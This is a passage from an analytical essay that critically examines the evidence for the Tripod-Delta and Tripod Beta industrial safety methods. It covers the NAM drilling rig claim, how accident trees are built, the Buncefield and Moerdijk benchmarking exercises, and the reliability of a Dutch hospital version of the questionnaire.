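A fall in accidents after a company used Tripod-Delta would be more persuasive than a correlation. The most specific claim of such a fall is in TÜV Rheinland's *Winning hearts and minds*, which reports that four drilling rigs had 30% fewer accidents in the six months after they used the method. The rigs were working for NAM (Nederlandse Aardolie Maatschappij), a joint venture between Shell and ExxonMobil. According to the same article, the method costs 25% as much as a traditional audit.

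The article first appeared in RISKworld, the newsletter of the consultancy Risktec. Another RISKworld article, *Accidents waiting to happen…*, presents Tripod-Delta as one of the tools Risktec uses in its work for clients, so Risktec had a commercial interest in good results.

TÜV Rheinland cites two sources for the two figures together, a 1999 paper by Watts in the proceedings of the First International Tripod Symposium and Pearce's 1996 and 1997 work "Tripod in Shell Expro". Shell Expro was Shell's British exploration and production business, so the claim about the Dutch rigs presumably comes from Watts. Neither source appears to be publicly available, and no other account of the rig study has turned up. Outsiders therefore cannot check how many accidents there were, what counted as an accident, what the managers changed after the survey or why they chose these four rigs.

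The cost figure is easier to believe, because a questionnaire does not require a team of auditors to spend days on a rig. But the figure may leave out the employees' time. At 15 seconds per question, 220 questions take 55 minutes, so 100 employees would spend about 90 hours answering them. An audit also serves a partly different purpose, since auditors can inspect the equipment and read the maintenance records themselves.

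### What a fall of 30% can show

Whether a 30% fall means much depends on the number of accidents. Suppose the four rigs had 20 accidents in the six months before the survey and 14 in the six months after. If the risk of an accident had not changed and the crews worked the same number of hours in both periods, each of the 34 accidents was equally likely to happen in either period. The chance of a fall at least this large is then the chance of getting 14 heads or fewer in 34 tosses of a fair coin, which is about one in five.

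The counts in this table are invented, and every row shows a fall of 30%.

| Accidents before | Accidents after | Chance of a fall at least this large with no real change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 31% |
| 20 | 14 | 20% |
| 50 | 35 | 6% |
| 100 | 70 | 1% |

A fall from 20 accidents to 14 could easily be due to luck, but a fall from 100 to 70 would be hard to explain that way. Such falls would be more likely to happen by luck than the table shows if accidents came in clusters, for example because one dropped load injured three people.

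Four rigs are unlikely to have had 100 serious accidents in six months. Suppose each rig had 100 workers who each worked 1,000 hours in that time, and the lost-time injury frequency was five per million hours. The four rigs together would have had only two lost-time injuries. A 30% fall makes sense only with a larger count, so the NAM figure probably included minor injuries, and perhaps accidents without injuries.

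When accidents are few, a real improvement can also go undetected. If the method reduced accidents by 30% on rigs that would otherwise have had 20, the difference would be statistically significant by the usual standard (less than a 5% chance of arising without a real change) only about one time in five. So a disappointing result from four rigs would not have been strong evidence against Tripod-Delta either.

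### Other reasons for a fall

The calculation above assumes that nobody chose the rigs because of their recent accidents. A company trying out a new safety tool may well start where accidents have been frequent, and then it should expect fewer accidents afterwards even if the tool is useless. This effect, called regression to the mean, occurs because an unusually bad period is usually partly bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat in full.

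For example, imagine 40 equally safe rigs that each average five accidents every six months. By chance, some will have two in a given period and others eight or nine. The four with the most accidents will typically have about nine each, or 36 in total. If a manager picks those four for a survey, their expected total for the next six months is 20, because they are no more dangerous than the rest. Accidents would fall by about 44% even if the survey changed nothing. In practice some rigs are more dangerous than others, which would make the fall smaller, but regression to the mean could still account for much or all of a 30% improvement.

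Comparison rigs would help separate regression to the mean from the effect of the method. The manager could list eight rigs with bad records and draw lots to decide which four to survey first. Regression to the mean would affect both groups about equally. If accidents then fell from 36 to 22 on the surveyed rigs and from 36 to 24 on the others, the apparent benefit would be two accidents, which could easily be luck. TÜV Rheinland mentions no comparison rigs in the NAM trial.

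Other changes at the time would also have affected the comparison rigs. Shell already had a programme of unsafe act auditing, and by Collinge's account the company's injury rate had been improving for decades. Drilling Contractor's *Pursuing a step change for safety* (1999) describes a worldwide safety campaign by the drilling industry. It cites figures from the oil company BP Amoco in which drilling accounted for 45% of lost-time accidents in exploration and production but only 23% of the hours worked, so drilling had about 2.7 times as many such accidents per hour as the rest of the business.

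That campaign may have started too late to affect the NAM rigs, though companies had presumably been worried about drilling accidents for some time. Its organizers thought that progress had slowed greatly. If they were right, the general trend would probably explain only a small part of a 30% fall within six months. The season could also matter, since two consecutive half-years may differ in how much winter weather they include.

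Changes in reporting can lower the accident count without preventing accidents. In *The measurement of accident-proneness*, van As (2001) studied eight Dutch gas and chemical organizations and found that one registered an accident whenever somebody was hurt, while another did so only if the victim was also unable to do a substitute job. Supervisors who know that head office is watching a trial have an incentive to find light work for an injured crew member.

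The people who evaluated Tripod-Delta also had an interest in its success. Six people wrote the 1991 platform paper. Four were psychologists who had developed the method, and another, J. P. Visser, was presumably the Shell manager who had brought Wagenaar's work into the company. Watts's paper appeared at a symposium devoted to Tripod, where people would probably have been less likely to present a failed trial.

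This does not mean that anyone was dishonest. The developers knew best how to run a survey, and they naturally worked with managers who were keen to act on the results. But such managers might have improved safety with almost any method that made them listen to their crews and fix what was broken. Selective publication is another problem. If ten companies tried a useless method on groups of rigs that averaged 20 accidents per period, one or two would probably still see a fall of 30% or more, and those results would be the most likely to appear in a newsletter.

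### Disasters are too rare to count

The developers reply, reasonably, that major accidents are too rare to validate an instrument against them directly. The same problem applies to audits, inspections and every other way of assessing the risk of disaster. In each of the eight organizations that van As studied, accidents had killed no more than one or two people over the previous decade.

Suppose that platforms with good profiles have one disaster per 1,000 years of operation, and platforms with bad profiles have two. If researchers followed 50 platforms of each kind for ten years, they would expect half a disaster in the good group and one in the bad group. The most likely results would be no disasters or a single one, and researchers could learn little about the profiles from either. They would have to follow the same 100 platforms for 400 years to expect 20 disasters in one group and 40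 in the other, which would be clear evidence.

The reply therefore explains why direct proof is missing but gives no reason to trust the profiles. The lack of data that prevents anyone from refuting Tripod-Delta also prevents its developers from showing that a good profile means a low risk of disaster.

One alternative is to test the method against minor injuries, which are much more common. Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues warn that these dominate injury rates and obscure what companies could learn about preventing serious injuries and deaths. Relying on minor injuries is a particular problem for Groeneweg, because he and van Dijk later argued that separate mechanisms produce personal injuries and disasters. If they are right, even a well-documented fall in injuries on the NAM rigs would be weak evidence that a blowout had become less likely there.

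Another alternative is to ask employees about accidents and near misses, as van As did. His survey asked ten questions about these and about colleagues' mistakes, and the 436 employees who took part answered them fairly consistently. He then compared answers from people in other industries with American accident statistics. Manufacturing scored as slightly more accident-prone than construction (15.4 against 14.7), although construction had more than four times as many deaths per worker. Van As concluded that the scale had only limited validity across industries but was acceptable for comparisons within the chemical industry. Part of the mismatch may arise because the answers and the statistics came from different countries, but answers that are consistent with one another can still be a poor guide to deaths.

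A better option is to count events that could have become disasters. Havtil, Norway's petroleum safety regulator, recorded no fatal accidents on the Norwegian continental shelf in 2025, but it counted 34 near misses that could have led to a major accident, excluding helicopter incidents. That year's incidents included five oil or gas leaks that did not ignite and 15 well control incidents, one of them serious. A gas leak is much closer to an explosion than a sprained ankle is, because leaking gas often needs only a spark to explode.

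At 34 a year, ten years would provide 340 near misses. Suppose half of the installations had poor profiles and near misses were 30% more frequent there. Those installations would have about 192 near misses and the others about 148, a difference that would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. A single company might have too few events, but it could share data with others. According to Gordon, three Norwegian oil companies and three contractors developed a common accident database, Synergi, in 1992, and Shell built one for its operations worldwide. So by the 1990s the industry could have tested the profiles against events more serious than minor injuries, if enough companies had surveyed their installations beforehand and let independent researchers compare the results.

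## Tripod Beta: tracing an accident back to the organization

Tripod Beta, the companion method, also uses near misses and accidents. Investigators draw the causes of an event as a tree. The Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, publishes the method. In *The Tripod Beta user guide* (2023), it divides an investigation into three stages, which deal with what happened, how it happened and why.

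### Trios, barriers and causation paths

Investigators first break the accident into "trios", each made up of an agent, an object and an event. The agent is whatever can change or damage something, such as steam under pressure. The object is the person or thing the agent acts on, and the event is the resulting change. *Tripod Beta*, an explanation by Wolters Kluwer, which sells software for the method, compares a trio to an AND gate because the event needs both the agent and the object. Wolters Kluwer calls the agent a "hazard" and lists an economic crisis as an example, since companies also use the method to investigate business losses.

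An event in one trio can be the agent or the object in the next. *Incident investigation from an industry's perspective* (Peuscher, 2018) lists the events of a road accident in which a tired driver's vehicle hits the roadside, rolls over and injures the driver's back. The rollover is the event in one trio and the agent in the next. Investigators can check a trio by asking whether the event could have happened without the agent or without the object. If it could, they have probably picked the wrong agent or object.

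In the second stage, investigators look for the barriers that should have kept the agent away from the object, or protected the object if the agent reached it. With a hot pipe, insulation does the first job and gloves do the second. Investigators mark each barrier as failed, missing or effective.

A complete barrier detects the danger, decides what to do and acts. The Energy Institute's *Useful tools and resources* warns that hospital investigators often count a diagnosis as a barrier, which is usually wrong because a diagnosis covers only one of these functions. By this standard, the warning light missing from the Herald of Free Enterprise would have been only part of a barrier, because somebody on the bridge would still have had to notice it and stop the ship.

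In the third stage, investigators explain why each barrier failed or was missing by tracing a "causation path" back through an immediate cause, a precondition and an underlying cause. Wolters Kluwer defines the immediate cause as an unsafe act, meaning the human act that defeated the barrier. The Energy Institute also accepts an unsafe situation. The precondition is the circumstance or state of mind behind the act. The underlying cause is a latent failure, such as a company's habit of leaving important decisions to untrained supervisors, rather than one supervisor's bad decision on the morning of the accident.

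### A steam burn, worked through

In this invented accident, a leaking joint in a steam line needs a new gasket. An operator closes a valve to isolate the line, a supervisor signs the work permit, and a fitter starts to loosen the bolts. The line is still under pressure. Steam escapes and burns the fitter's forearm, but a face shield protects their eyes.

The tree has two trios. In the first, the agent is the steam in the line, the object is the joint and the event is the escape of steam. In the second, the agent is the escaping steam, the object is the fitter and the event is the burn.

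Either of two barriers would have prevented the escape. The first was isolation, which meant closing the right valve. The second was a pressure check, in which someone opens a small drain valve before the work starts and stops the job if steam comes out. Both failed, for different reasons.

| | Isolation of the line | Pressure check |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate cause | The operator closed the valve on the neighbouring line | The fitter loosened the bolts before anyone had opened the drain valve |
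| Precondition | The operator mistook one valve for the other, since they looked alike and had no labels | The fitter took the signed permit to mean that the supervisor had made the check |
| Underlying cause | The company's engineering standard does not require labels on the valves of parallel lines | The permit form has a single signature for isolation and pressure check, and does not name the person who must make the check |
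| General failure type | Design | Procedures |

The face shield goes into the second trio as an effective barrier. If the site's standards require fitters to wear heat-resistant sleeves for this job, the sleeves go there too, as a missing barrier, and the investigators have to find out why nobody provided them.

The evidence usually gets weaker from the top of the table to the bottom. Anyone can see which valve is closed. Only the fitter can tell investigators what he or she believed about the permit, and the fitter may be afraid of losing the job. To blame the permit form, investigators must judge what the fitter would have done with a better one.

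The investigators can strengthen that last step by looking beyond the accident. For example, they could ask ten other fitters who is supposed to make the pressure check. If all ten give the same correct answer, the form is probably not the problem. If half name the supervisor and half the operator, the confusion existed before the accident and could have hurt someone else.

Peuscher gives a similar example, in which pressure trapped in a ball valve killed a worker, and suggests different questions for each level of the company. Did the workers know that pressure could remain in such a valve, and did they feel free to ask about it? Did the supervisor check the conditions in the field, or was there time pressure? Did the company's leaders allow enough time to prepare the job, and did they consider competence when they selected the contractor? Investigators who speak only to the workers may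 never learn the answers to the questions about the leaders.

Those questions could also lengthen the tree for the steam burn. Suppose the supervisor signed the permit in the office because managers had scheduled 40 jobs for that morning. The failed pressure check would then have a second underlying cause, which belongs under incompatible goals.

### Adding up many investigations

Investigators can sort underlying causes by general failure type. The Energy Institute offers 11 tables of common preconditions and underlying causes, presumably one for each type, to help them do this consistently. The steam burn would add one cause to design and one to procedures. After a few dozen accidents, a company can draw a bar chart of the totals, much like a failure state profile.

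The two charts measure different things, however. A Tripod-Delta bar shows how employees' answers compare with those from similar organizations. A Tripod Beta bar shows how often investigators found a type of failure behind accidents, usually without a comparison. If procedures have the tallest bar in a Tripod Beta chart, the company's procedures may be unusually bad, or procedures may contribute to most accidents everywhere.

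The totals also depend on how the company counts. Suppose it investigates a large fire at length and finds 12 underlying causes. It also investigates nine minor accidents briefly and finds two underlying causes for each.

| | Causes found in the fire | Causes found in the minor accidents | Total causes | Accidents involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 8 | 1 | 9 | 2 of 10 |
| Design | 1 | 7 (in seven accidents) | 8 | 8 of 10 |
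| All other types | 3 | 10 | 13 | – |

Procedures rank first if the company counts causes, but design ranks first by a wide margin if it counts the accidents in which each type played a part. The second count seems better for finding recurring weaknesses, because one thorough investigation cannot dominate it. But if the fire was the only event that could have killed many people, the company might have good reason to start with the eight problems in its procedures. It should publish both counts, or at least say which one it used.

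De Bruin and Swuste built a profile of this kind in 2008 from hypothetical accidents. They worked at a Shell research site, where the company was planning experimental facilities at a new location. They used Tripod Beta to identify the barriers and general failure types for ten major hazard scenarios from an earlier study. Design was the most frequent type, with maintenance management a distant second.

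This use of the method is attractive because it gives designers a list of weaknesses while they can still change the drawings. It also brings Tripod Beta close to the purpose of Tripod-Delta. But the profile is weak evidence about what usually goes wrong at research sites. Analysts can only give an imagined accident the causes they can imagine, and because this study aimed to reduce hazards through better design, they had a reason to classify doubtful cases as design failures. In the steam burn, for instance, they would probably blame the engineering standard for the missing labels, while a maintenance manager might blame the people who should have inspected the valves.

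### From Shell's tables to Tripod lite

The first version of Tripod Beta, from around 1990, used tables, but by 1994 Shell's investigators were drawing trees. *Accident Investigation Using the Tripod Method* (1994) describes a "Tripod accident analysis tree" that traces unsafe acts back to latent failures in areas such as design and training. Software for drawing the trees followed, and Shell later passed the method to an independent body, the Stichting Tripod Foundation.

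The foundation still maintains Tripod Beta and has a network of accredited practitioners and trainers. Version 6 of the guide came out in April 2023. The Energy Institute's *Tripod Beta* (2023), the guide's sales page, offers it to non-members for £170 and calls the method a "gold standard", but this is the publisher describing its own product.

The status of Tripod-Delta is less clear. The Energy Institute's resources for practitioners support Tripod Beta and include no Delta questionnaire. Consultancies may still use Delta with clients, as Risktec has done, but the foundation does not seem to maintain a public guide to the method.

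A newer tool covers events that are too small for a full investigation. The Energy Institute's *Tripod lite* describes a free form, available as a PDF or a spreadsheet, that a supervisor can complete in as little as two hours. The form has a simplified diagram of the barriers and drop-down menus for choosing causes. The Institute argues that a more systematic look at earlier minor events would often have revealed the causes of serious accidents. Since everyone chooses from the same menus, a company can add up the results from many events, and the Institute suggests imagining what could be learned from 1,000 near misses.

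At two hours each, 1,000 near misses would take 2,000 hours to investigate, or a little more than one person's working year. A large oil company could easily afford that, but the quality of the answers is a bigger worry. In two hours, a supervisor can find out who closed which valve, but will rarely have time to read the engineering standard or ask a manager about the schedule, and so may well choose an underlying cause from the menu on a general impression. Adding up 1,000 impressions averages out much of the random error, but not a prejudice that most supervisors share, such as the belief that head office writes bad procedures.

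The licence also lets companies change the menu options without asking permission. A hospital can replace terms that make sense only on an oil platform, but its totals may then no longer be comparable with anyone else's.

### Would two investigators draw the same tree?

If the causes in a tree depend mainly on who drew it, neither a single investigation nor a profile built from many is reliable. Ahmadi, Mortazavi and colleagues (2019), in *Validity and consistency assessment of accident analysis methods in the petroleum industry*, examined this problem for the industry's six most commonly used methods. They trained ten assessors in a workshop and had them analyse two real cases, a personal accident and a process safety accident, which involves a failure of the plant itself. The most consistent method averaged about 70% consistency.

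The most accurate methods were the systematic cause analysis technique for the personal accident and the bowtie, a diagram of the barriers before and after an event, for the process safety accident. Two accidents are a small sample, and a method that works well on one type of accident may do worse on another. But even the best method scored only about 70%, with assessors who had all attended the same workshop, which suggests that a company should not expect near-perfect agreement from any of them.

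Small disagreements can add up along a causation path. Suppose two investigators have a 70% chance of agreeing at each of the three steps, independently of the other steps. They will agree on the whole path only about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). In practice the steps are connected, so the figure could be higher or lower.

A profile may be more reliable than the individual trees, because investigators can name different underlying causes and still choose the same general failure type. One might blame the permit form and another the manual that explains it, and both would count as procedures. But investigators can also agree on the facts and disagree on the type, as with the missing valve labels. A company could find out which effect is larger by having two teams investigate the same 20 accidents separately and comparing their bar charts.

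Rival methods have the same problem. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2024) notes that little is known about the reliability of methods that look for causes across a whole system, despite their growing popularity.

A different kind of comparison favoured Tripod Beta. In *Comparison of Management Oversight and Risk Tree and Tripod-Beta*, Mohammadfam, Soleimani and colleagues (2015) analysed excavation accidents with both Tripod Beta and the Management Oversight and Risk Tree, another investigation method. They found 41 preconditions and 81 latent causes with Tripod Beta, and 27 root causes with the other method. They also scored both methods against a set of criteria, giving Tripod Beta 0.664 and the Management Oversight and Risk Tree 0.33.

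A longer list may be more complete, but it may also describe the same weakness several times or include causes that made no difference. The scores depend on the researchers' choice of criteria and weights. They are a reasonable guide to which method suits a safety department, but they do not establish that the 81 causes were real.

### Buncefield and Moerdijk

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre organized a broader comparison, which ended with a workshop in Italy in December 2018. Allford and Wood (2021) report in *Accident Analysis Benchmarking Exercise* that eleven volunteer teams signed up and six finished. Each team picked its own accidents and methods and worked from existing investigation reports.

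One team analyzed the 2014 explosions at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, but used five methods other than Tripod. Another team applied Tripod Beta to the 2005 explosions and fire at the Buncefield oil depot in England.

Maureen Wood of the Joint Research Centre was one of the Buncefield team's three members. Wood (2019), in *Accident Analysis Benchmarking Exercise Workshop*, says that Tripod Beta forces disciplined thinking about barriers and is good for establishing management failures on the site. The method was awkward when one barrier had several latent failures behind it, or when a long chain of them led away from the site. At Buncefield, one such chain led to corporate management and another to the supplier and installation of equipment. A team member complained that the diagram became so clumsy it "almost discourages you from making these connections".

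Allford and Wood record the team's view that Tripod Beta is excellent for understanding direct causes but "does not really work well for indirect causes". This is a serious criticism, because the method exists to connect accidents with distant decisions. The team partly blamed the drawing, but also thought the method had no satisfactory way to describe complicated relations between indirect causes. Accredited investigators with more practice might have managed better. But a company that uses Tripod Beta should at least check whether its investigators leave out a contractor or a head office decision because there is no room for it on the screen.

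The team also found that using the method had led it to look things up. It had entered a sprinkler failure at two places in the tree. At one, it learned that good practice would not have called for a sprinkler, which improved the tree. At the other, it had to assume that there had been a sprinkler system and that the explosion had disabled it. That entry remained a guess, which readers could mistake for a fact when they saw it in a neat diagram.

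The team gave Tripod Beta mixed ratings. The analysis took only days and produced a useful diagram, but the method was not easy to learn and the software was expensive, though the Energy Institute offers PowerPoint symbols for drawing a tree without it. Tripod Beta covered causes up to the level of the company, while AcciMap, which arranges causes by level from equipment up to government, also covered regulators and ministries. The Joint Research Centre's table of results has a column for whether different analysts would reach more or less the same result. The team answered "yes" for AcciMap and left the entry for Tripod Beta blank. The "yes" was an opinion, because the teams did not have several people independently repeat the same analysis.

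Nobody used Tripod Beta on Moerdijk, but that team's experience is relevant to the method. The Joint Research Centre's record of the work includes comments from four analysts. Bert Wolting used Storybuilder, a database of the paths that accidents take, and found no serious gaps in the available information. Frank Verschueren used AcciMap, found little about higher management's decisions, and wanted to know why deficiencies in Shell's safety management system had gone undetected. Nancy Leveson used CAST, a method Leveson had developed to examine how a whole system failed to control a danger. That analysis left several dozen questions unanswered, many about why the accident occurred.

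So one analyst considered the information nearly complete, while two others thought it lacked much of what they needed, probably because each method requires different information. Leveson argued that CAST provides much more useful information than other methods, and two colleagues asked for proof. Nobody could settle the matter from the documents, because the missing information about Shell's managers could have come only from a new investigation.

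### Finding what the categories ask for

One participant in the exercise remarked, "You find what you seek", about investigation reports that contain little on how a company is governed. The remark applies just as well to reports that contain a lot about it, because Tripod Beta requires investigators to end every causation path with a weakness in the organization. Investigators who follow the method will therefore always find one.

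Suppose both valves in the steam burn had carried large, clean labels, and the operator had misread one. The investigators would still need to name an underlying cause. They could blame the training, because it had not taught operators to read each label twice, or the design, because the handles were the same colour. Either might be true, but they could say something similar about almost any accident. So it would be circular to cite the latent failures that Tripod investigations keep finding as evidence that latent failures cause accidents.

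The categories can also leave out causes. Researchers who used Tripod Beta on 68 oil and gas accidents from 2005 to 2016 concluded that it neglected supervision failures, which they found in 66% of the accidents, and unsafe conditions as immediate causes, which they found in 55%. They added both to their own version. The Energy Institute's current description includes unsafe situations among the immediate causes, which addresses at least part of the criticism.

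Defenders of the method can reply that every investigator has categories, written down or not. An investigator without a list is likely to stop at the person who closed the wrong valve, since that cause is the easiest to find and the company may be happy to accept it. With a written list, others can at least see what the investigator looked for and argue about what is missing. Ahmadi and colleagues also concluded that predefined causes and a logic tree could make analyses more sensitive and consistent.

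The reply justifies using categories to search for causes, but it does not show that the causes found are real. Two investigators with the same list can agree and both be wrong. There is a further dispute about whether such distant causes are worth pursuing even when they are real.

A company can reduce the problem by letting investigators write "no organizational cause found" and by asking for evidence from outside the accident. If it suspects that missing labels contributed to the accident, it can compare how often operators close the wrong valve on labelled and unlabelled lines. Suppose it finds one mistake in 500 jobs on labelled lines and nine in 500 on unlabelled ones. If labels made no difference, unlabelled lines would account for nine or more of the ten mistakes only about 1% of the time. The company would still have to consider whether the unlabelled lines were older or harder to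 reach, but it would have evidence against the missing labels that did not depend on the list of categories.

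## Thirteen Dutch hospital departments

Like accident investigators, people who fill in a Tripod-Delta questionnaire can disagree. If colleagues in one workplace give very different answers, their average may depend more on who took part than on how the workplace is run. Van Schoten and colleagues tested for this in thirteen hospital departments and published enough detail for others to redo much of the arithmetic.

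### A Tripod questionnaire for hospitals

The researchers started from Tripod Delta Lite, an existing short version of the industrial questionnaire. It has 75 yes-or-no questions, 15 on each of five general failure types: procedures, training, communication, incompatible goals and organization. The results therefore don't apply to the other six types, such as hardware and maintenance management.

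Fourteen experts, all nurses or researchers with experience in health care, reviewed the questions. The nurses mostly suggested wording that suited hospital work. The researchers commented on the structure and the answer options, and the team then replaced the yes/no answers with a five-point scale from "totally disagree" to "totally agree".

Van Schoten and colleagues wrote that these changes left the questions' underlying assumptions intact. That is doubtful, because the industrial questions are mostly about events that can be checked, while hospital staff had to think of the last six months and rate statements such as "Important information is often sent to the wrong department in the hospital". Two nurses who have each seen three misdirected messages may disagree about whether three is "often".

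The departments came from one academic hospital, where three department heads volunteered, and one general hospital, where the director decided that all ten departments would participate. Between December 2011 and March 2012 the researchers invited 1,015 people, and 626 filled in the questionnaire, a response rate of 61.7%. They left out 32 who had stopped before the halfway point and analysed the other 594. Nearly half of the respondents were nurses and only 43 were physicians.

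### Does an answer describe the department or the person?

When a nurse rates procedures badly, the department may have poor procedures or the nurse may be a harsh judge. One nurse's answers aren't enough to tell which. But if the procedures are poor, the nurse's colleagues should also tend to rate them badly, and staff in better-run departments should tend to rate their own procedures higher.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how far this happens. It is the share of all the variation in scores that lies between departments:

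ρ = variance between departments ÷ (variance between departments + variance between people in the same department)

A ρ of 0 means colleagues' answers are no more alike than those of people from different departments, and a ρ of 1 means everyone in a department gives the same score. For incompatible goals, the variance was 0.006 between departments and 0.158 between people, so ρ was 0.006 ÷ 0.164, or about 3.7%.

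| General failure type | Variance between departments (ρ) | Reliability for individuals | Reliability for departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 6.4% | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Training | 6.9% | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Communication | 7.6% | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Incompatible goals | 3.7% | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Organization | 8.5% | 0.78 | 0.73 |

For every type, more than 90% of the variation in scores was between people in the same department. Differences between departments were statistically significant only for communication and organization. On incompatible goals, department averages ranged from 2.01 to 2.24 on the five-point scale, while individual scores ranged from about 1 to 3.4.

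Reliability for individuals is high if a person's 15 answers on a type are consistent with each other. They will be consistent if the person reports accurately on a badly run department, but also if the person takes a gloomy view of everything. Reliability for departments is how well the averages distinguish between departments, and the usual minimum is 0.70. Incompatible goals fell well short of that and procedures just missed it. Apart from incompatible goals, the types are in exactly opposite order in the two reliability columns, so high reliability for individuals is no evidence of high reliability for departments.

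In other hospital surveys, most of the variation is also between individuals, though perhaps not to the same degree. Sorra and Dyer (2010), in *Multilevel psychometric properties of the AHRQ hospital survey on patient safety culture*, analysed answers from 50,513 staff in 331 American hospitals. Depending on the question, 6% to 23% of the variance lay between hospital units, with an average of 10%. Single questions are noisier than 15-question scores, which should have lowered the American percentages, but units in hundreds of hospitals presumably differ more than departments in two.

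Researchers also use rules of thumb to decide when to treat staff answers as a score for the whole unit. *The influence of organizational context on the use of research by nurses*, a study of Canadian children's hospitals, gives minimums of 0.10 for the intraclass correlation and 0.60 for the reliability of the unit's average. None of the five Tripod types reached the minimum for intraclass correlation, but four passed the one for reliability.

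Answers can be accurate even when the intraclass correlation is low. If all thirteen departments had equally confusing procedures, every nurse could report this accurately and ρ would still be close to zero. Some of the variation between colleagues may also reflect real differences in their work, as it may have among the rig staff in Shell's desert trial. But with correlations this low, a hospital needs many respondents to tell its departments apart.

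### How many respondents a department needs

Averaging reduces the effect of personal differences. If the total variance is set at 1, the true differences between departments account for ρ of it and the differences between colleagues for 1 − ρ. In an average of n people, the personal part shrinks to (1 − ρ) ÷ n. The reliability of the average is the true part divided by the sum of both parts, which simplifies to

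reliability = nρ ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For incompatible goals, ρ is 0.037, so the result is 0.74 ÷ 1.703, or 0.43, with 20 respondents and 2.775 ÷ 3.738, or 0.74, with 75. The table compares this approximation with van Schoten and colleagues' published figures.

| Respondents per department | Approximation | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 75 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
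| 150 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The published figures are lower because the researchers' model includes a further source of error. The approximation treats each person's score as exact, but 15 questions only estimate what a person thinks, and 15 others would have given a slightly different estimate. Corsi, Subramanian and colleagues (2012), in *Environmental Profile of a Community's Health (EPOCH)*, used the same kind of model to measure neighbourhoods through their residents' answers. They write that the reliability of a group's score depends on the number of questions and how consistent they are, the number of respondents, and how far respondents agree.

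The extra error can be calculated from the reliability for individuals, which was 0.80 on incompatible goals. This implies an error variance of 0.158 × (1 ÷ 0.80 − 1), or about 0.04, and adding it to 0.158 gives about 0.198. With 20 respondents the reliability is then 0.006 ÷ (0.006 + 0.198 ÷ 20), or 0.38, and with 75 it is about 0.70, as in the published table.

The comparison also shows that a longer questionnaire would help little. Even if the questions measured each person's view perfectly, reliability with 20 respondents would rise only from 0.38 to 0.43. Doubling the number of respondents to 40 would raise it to 0.55.

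Suppose a hospital manager picks two departments at random and wants to know which has more trouble with incompatible goals. If scores follow a normal distribution and 20 people have answered in each department, comparing the averages will give the right answer about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 75 respondents in each, it will do so about 82% of the time. The averages are useful for deciding where to hold the first interviews, but they are a poor basis for judging a head of department.

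Few departments can supply 75 respondents. In this study, only neurology (92) and the thorax centre (131) had that many, and orthopaedics had 16. Van Schoten and colleagues advise hospitals not to compare departments on incompatible goals unless each department has enough respondents.

This is a serious gap, because in *Patient safety* (2010) the Leiden researchers van Beuzekom, Boer and colleagues call incompatible goals one of the most fundamental "latent risk factors", their name for general failure types in hospitals. They argue that all behaviour can be seen as adapting to conflicts, and that people make errors when they choose the wrong side. In an operating room, for instance, an urgent operation may conflict with the checks that should come before it.

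### Five bars that rise and fall together

A failure state profile is useful only if the scores for different types can vary separately. Van Schoten and colleagues found that departments with a bad score on one type tended to have bad scores on the others. The correlations between types ranged from 0.29, for procedures and training, to 0.83, for communication and organization. Nine of the ten correlations were higher for departments than for individuals.

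Sorra and Dyer suggest that two scales should correlate below about 0.80 to count as measuring different things. Four of the ten pairs in the Dutch study reached or passed that level, and three of those involved incompatible goals. The average correlation between types was 0.68 for departments, while the average between Sorra and Dyer's 12 scales was 0.50 for hospital units.

Thirteen departments are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single figure. By an ordinary calculation, a correlation of 0.83 among thirteen departments is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.95. The paper describes all the correlations as statistically significant, but 0.29 would not be significant on a standard test with so few departments.

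The pattern matters because managers are supposed to compare the bars and start with the worst. With 40 respondents, a department's score has a reliability of 0.72 on communication and 0.74 on organization. But the published variances and correlations imply a reliability of only about 0.5 for the difference between the two scores, because they mostly measure the same thing. If organization looks somewhat worse than communication, another group of respondents could easily reverse the order. The difference between procedures and training is more reliable, at about 0.7, because those two types overlap much less.

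One explanation for the overlap, from Tripod theory, is that a department with weak management will probably communicate badly and divide up its work badly. In that case the scores are right, but a manager who treats the tallest bar as a separate problem may miss the common cause.

Morale could produce the same pattern. Van Beuzekom's doctoral thesis, *Latent Risk Factors in Operating Theatres and Intensive Care Units* (2012), reports that scores on a related questionnaire predicted job satisfaction, stress and the intention to leave "rather well" in the anaesthesia teams of three hospitals. Van Beuzekom takes this as evidence that poor working conditions make staff unhappy. Unhappy staff may also rate everything lower, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate the two effects.

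### A favourable conclusion with a large exception

Van Schoten and colleagues concluded that hospitals can use the questionnaire to look for risks in advance. They warned that it may not be sensitive enough to detect differences between departments, and that hospitals should interpret such differences with care.

A hospital could probably learn little from the scores without comparing them with something. The thirteen departments averaged 2.92 on procedures and 2.12 on training, with higher scores indicating more risk. Without a reference group like the one in the industrial method, nobody can tell whether procedures were the weaker area. The thirteen departments could not serve as that group if the questionnaire barely distinguished between them.

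The researchers considered three explanations for the small differences. The departments may really have been alike, because each hospital applied the same policies in all its departments. The questionnaire may not have been sensitive enough. The third possibility was that individual answers varied widely. The researchers wrote that they found no indication of this, which is puzzling because most of the variance in their results was between individuals. With only two hospitals, they could not determine which explanation was right.

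Because the departments differed so little, the study recommended improvements "at the individual level throughout the hospitals". It makes sense to work throughout the hospitals, because a weakness that every department shares is best repaired for the whole hospital. But the similarity between departments doesn't imply that the improvements should target individuals. Staff in every department may be working with the same confusing protocol, in which case the hospital should rewrite it.

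The researchers also did not count adverse events (harm to patients caused by their medical care), so the study provides no evidence of predictive validity. Groeneweg, who had helped develop Tripod, was one of the seven authors, and the Stichting Tripod Foundation shares the copyright in the hospital questionnaire. The unflattering figures are more credible because an interested party had little reason to exaggerate them.

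### Operating rooms and intensive care

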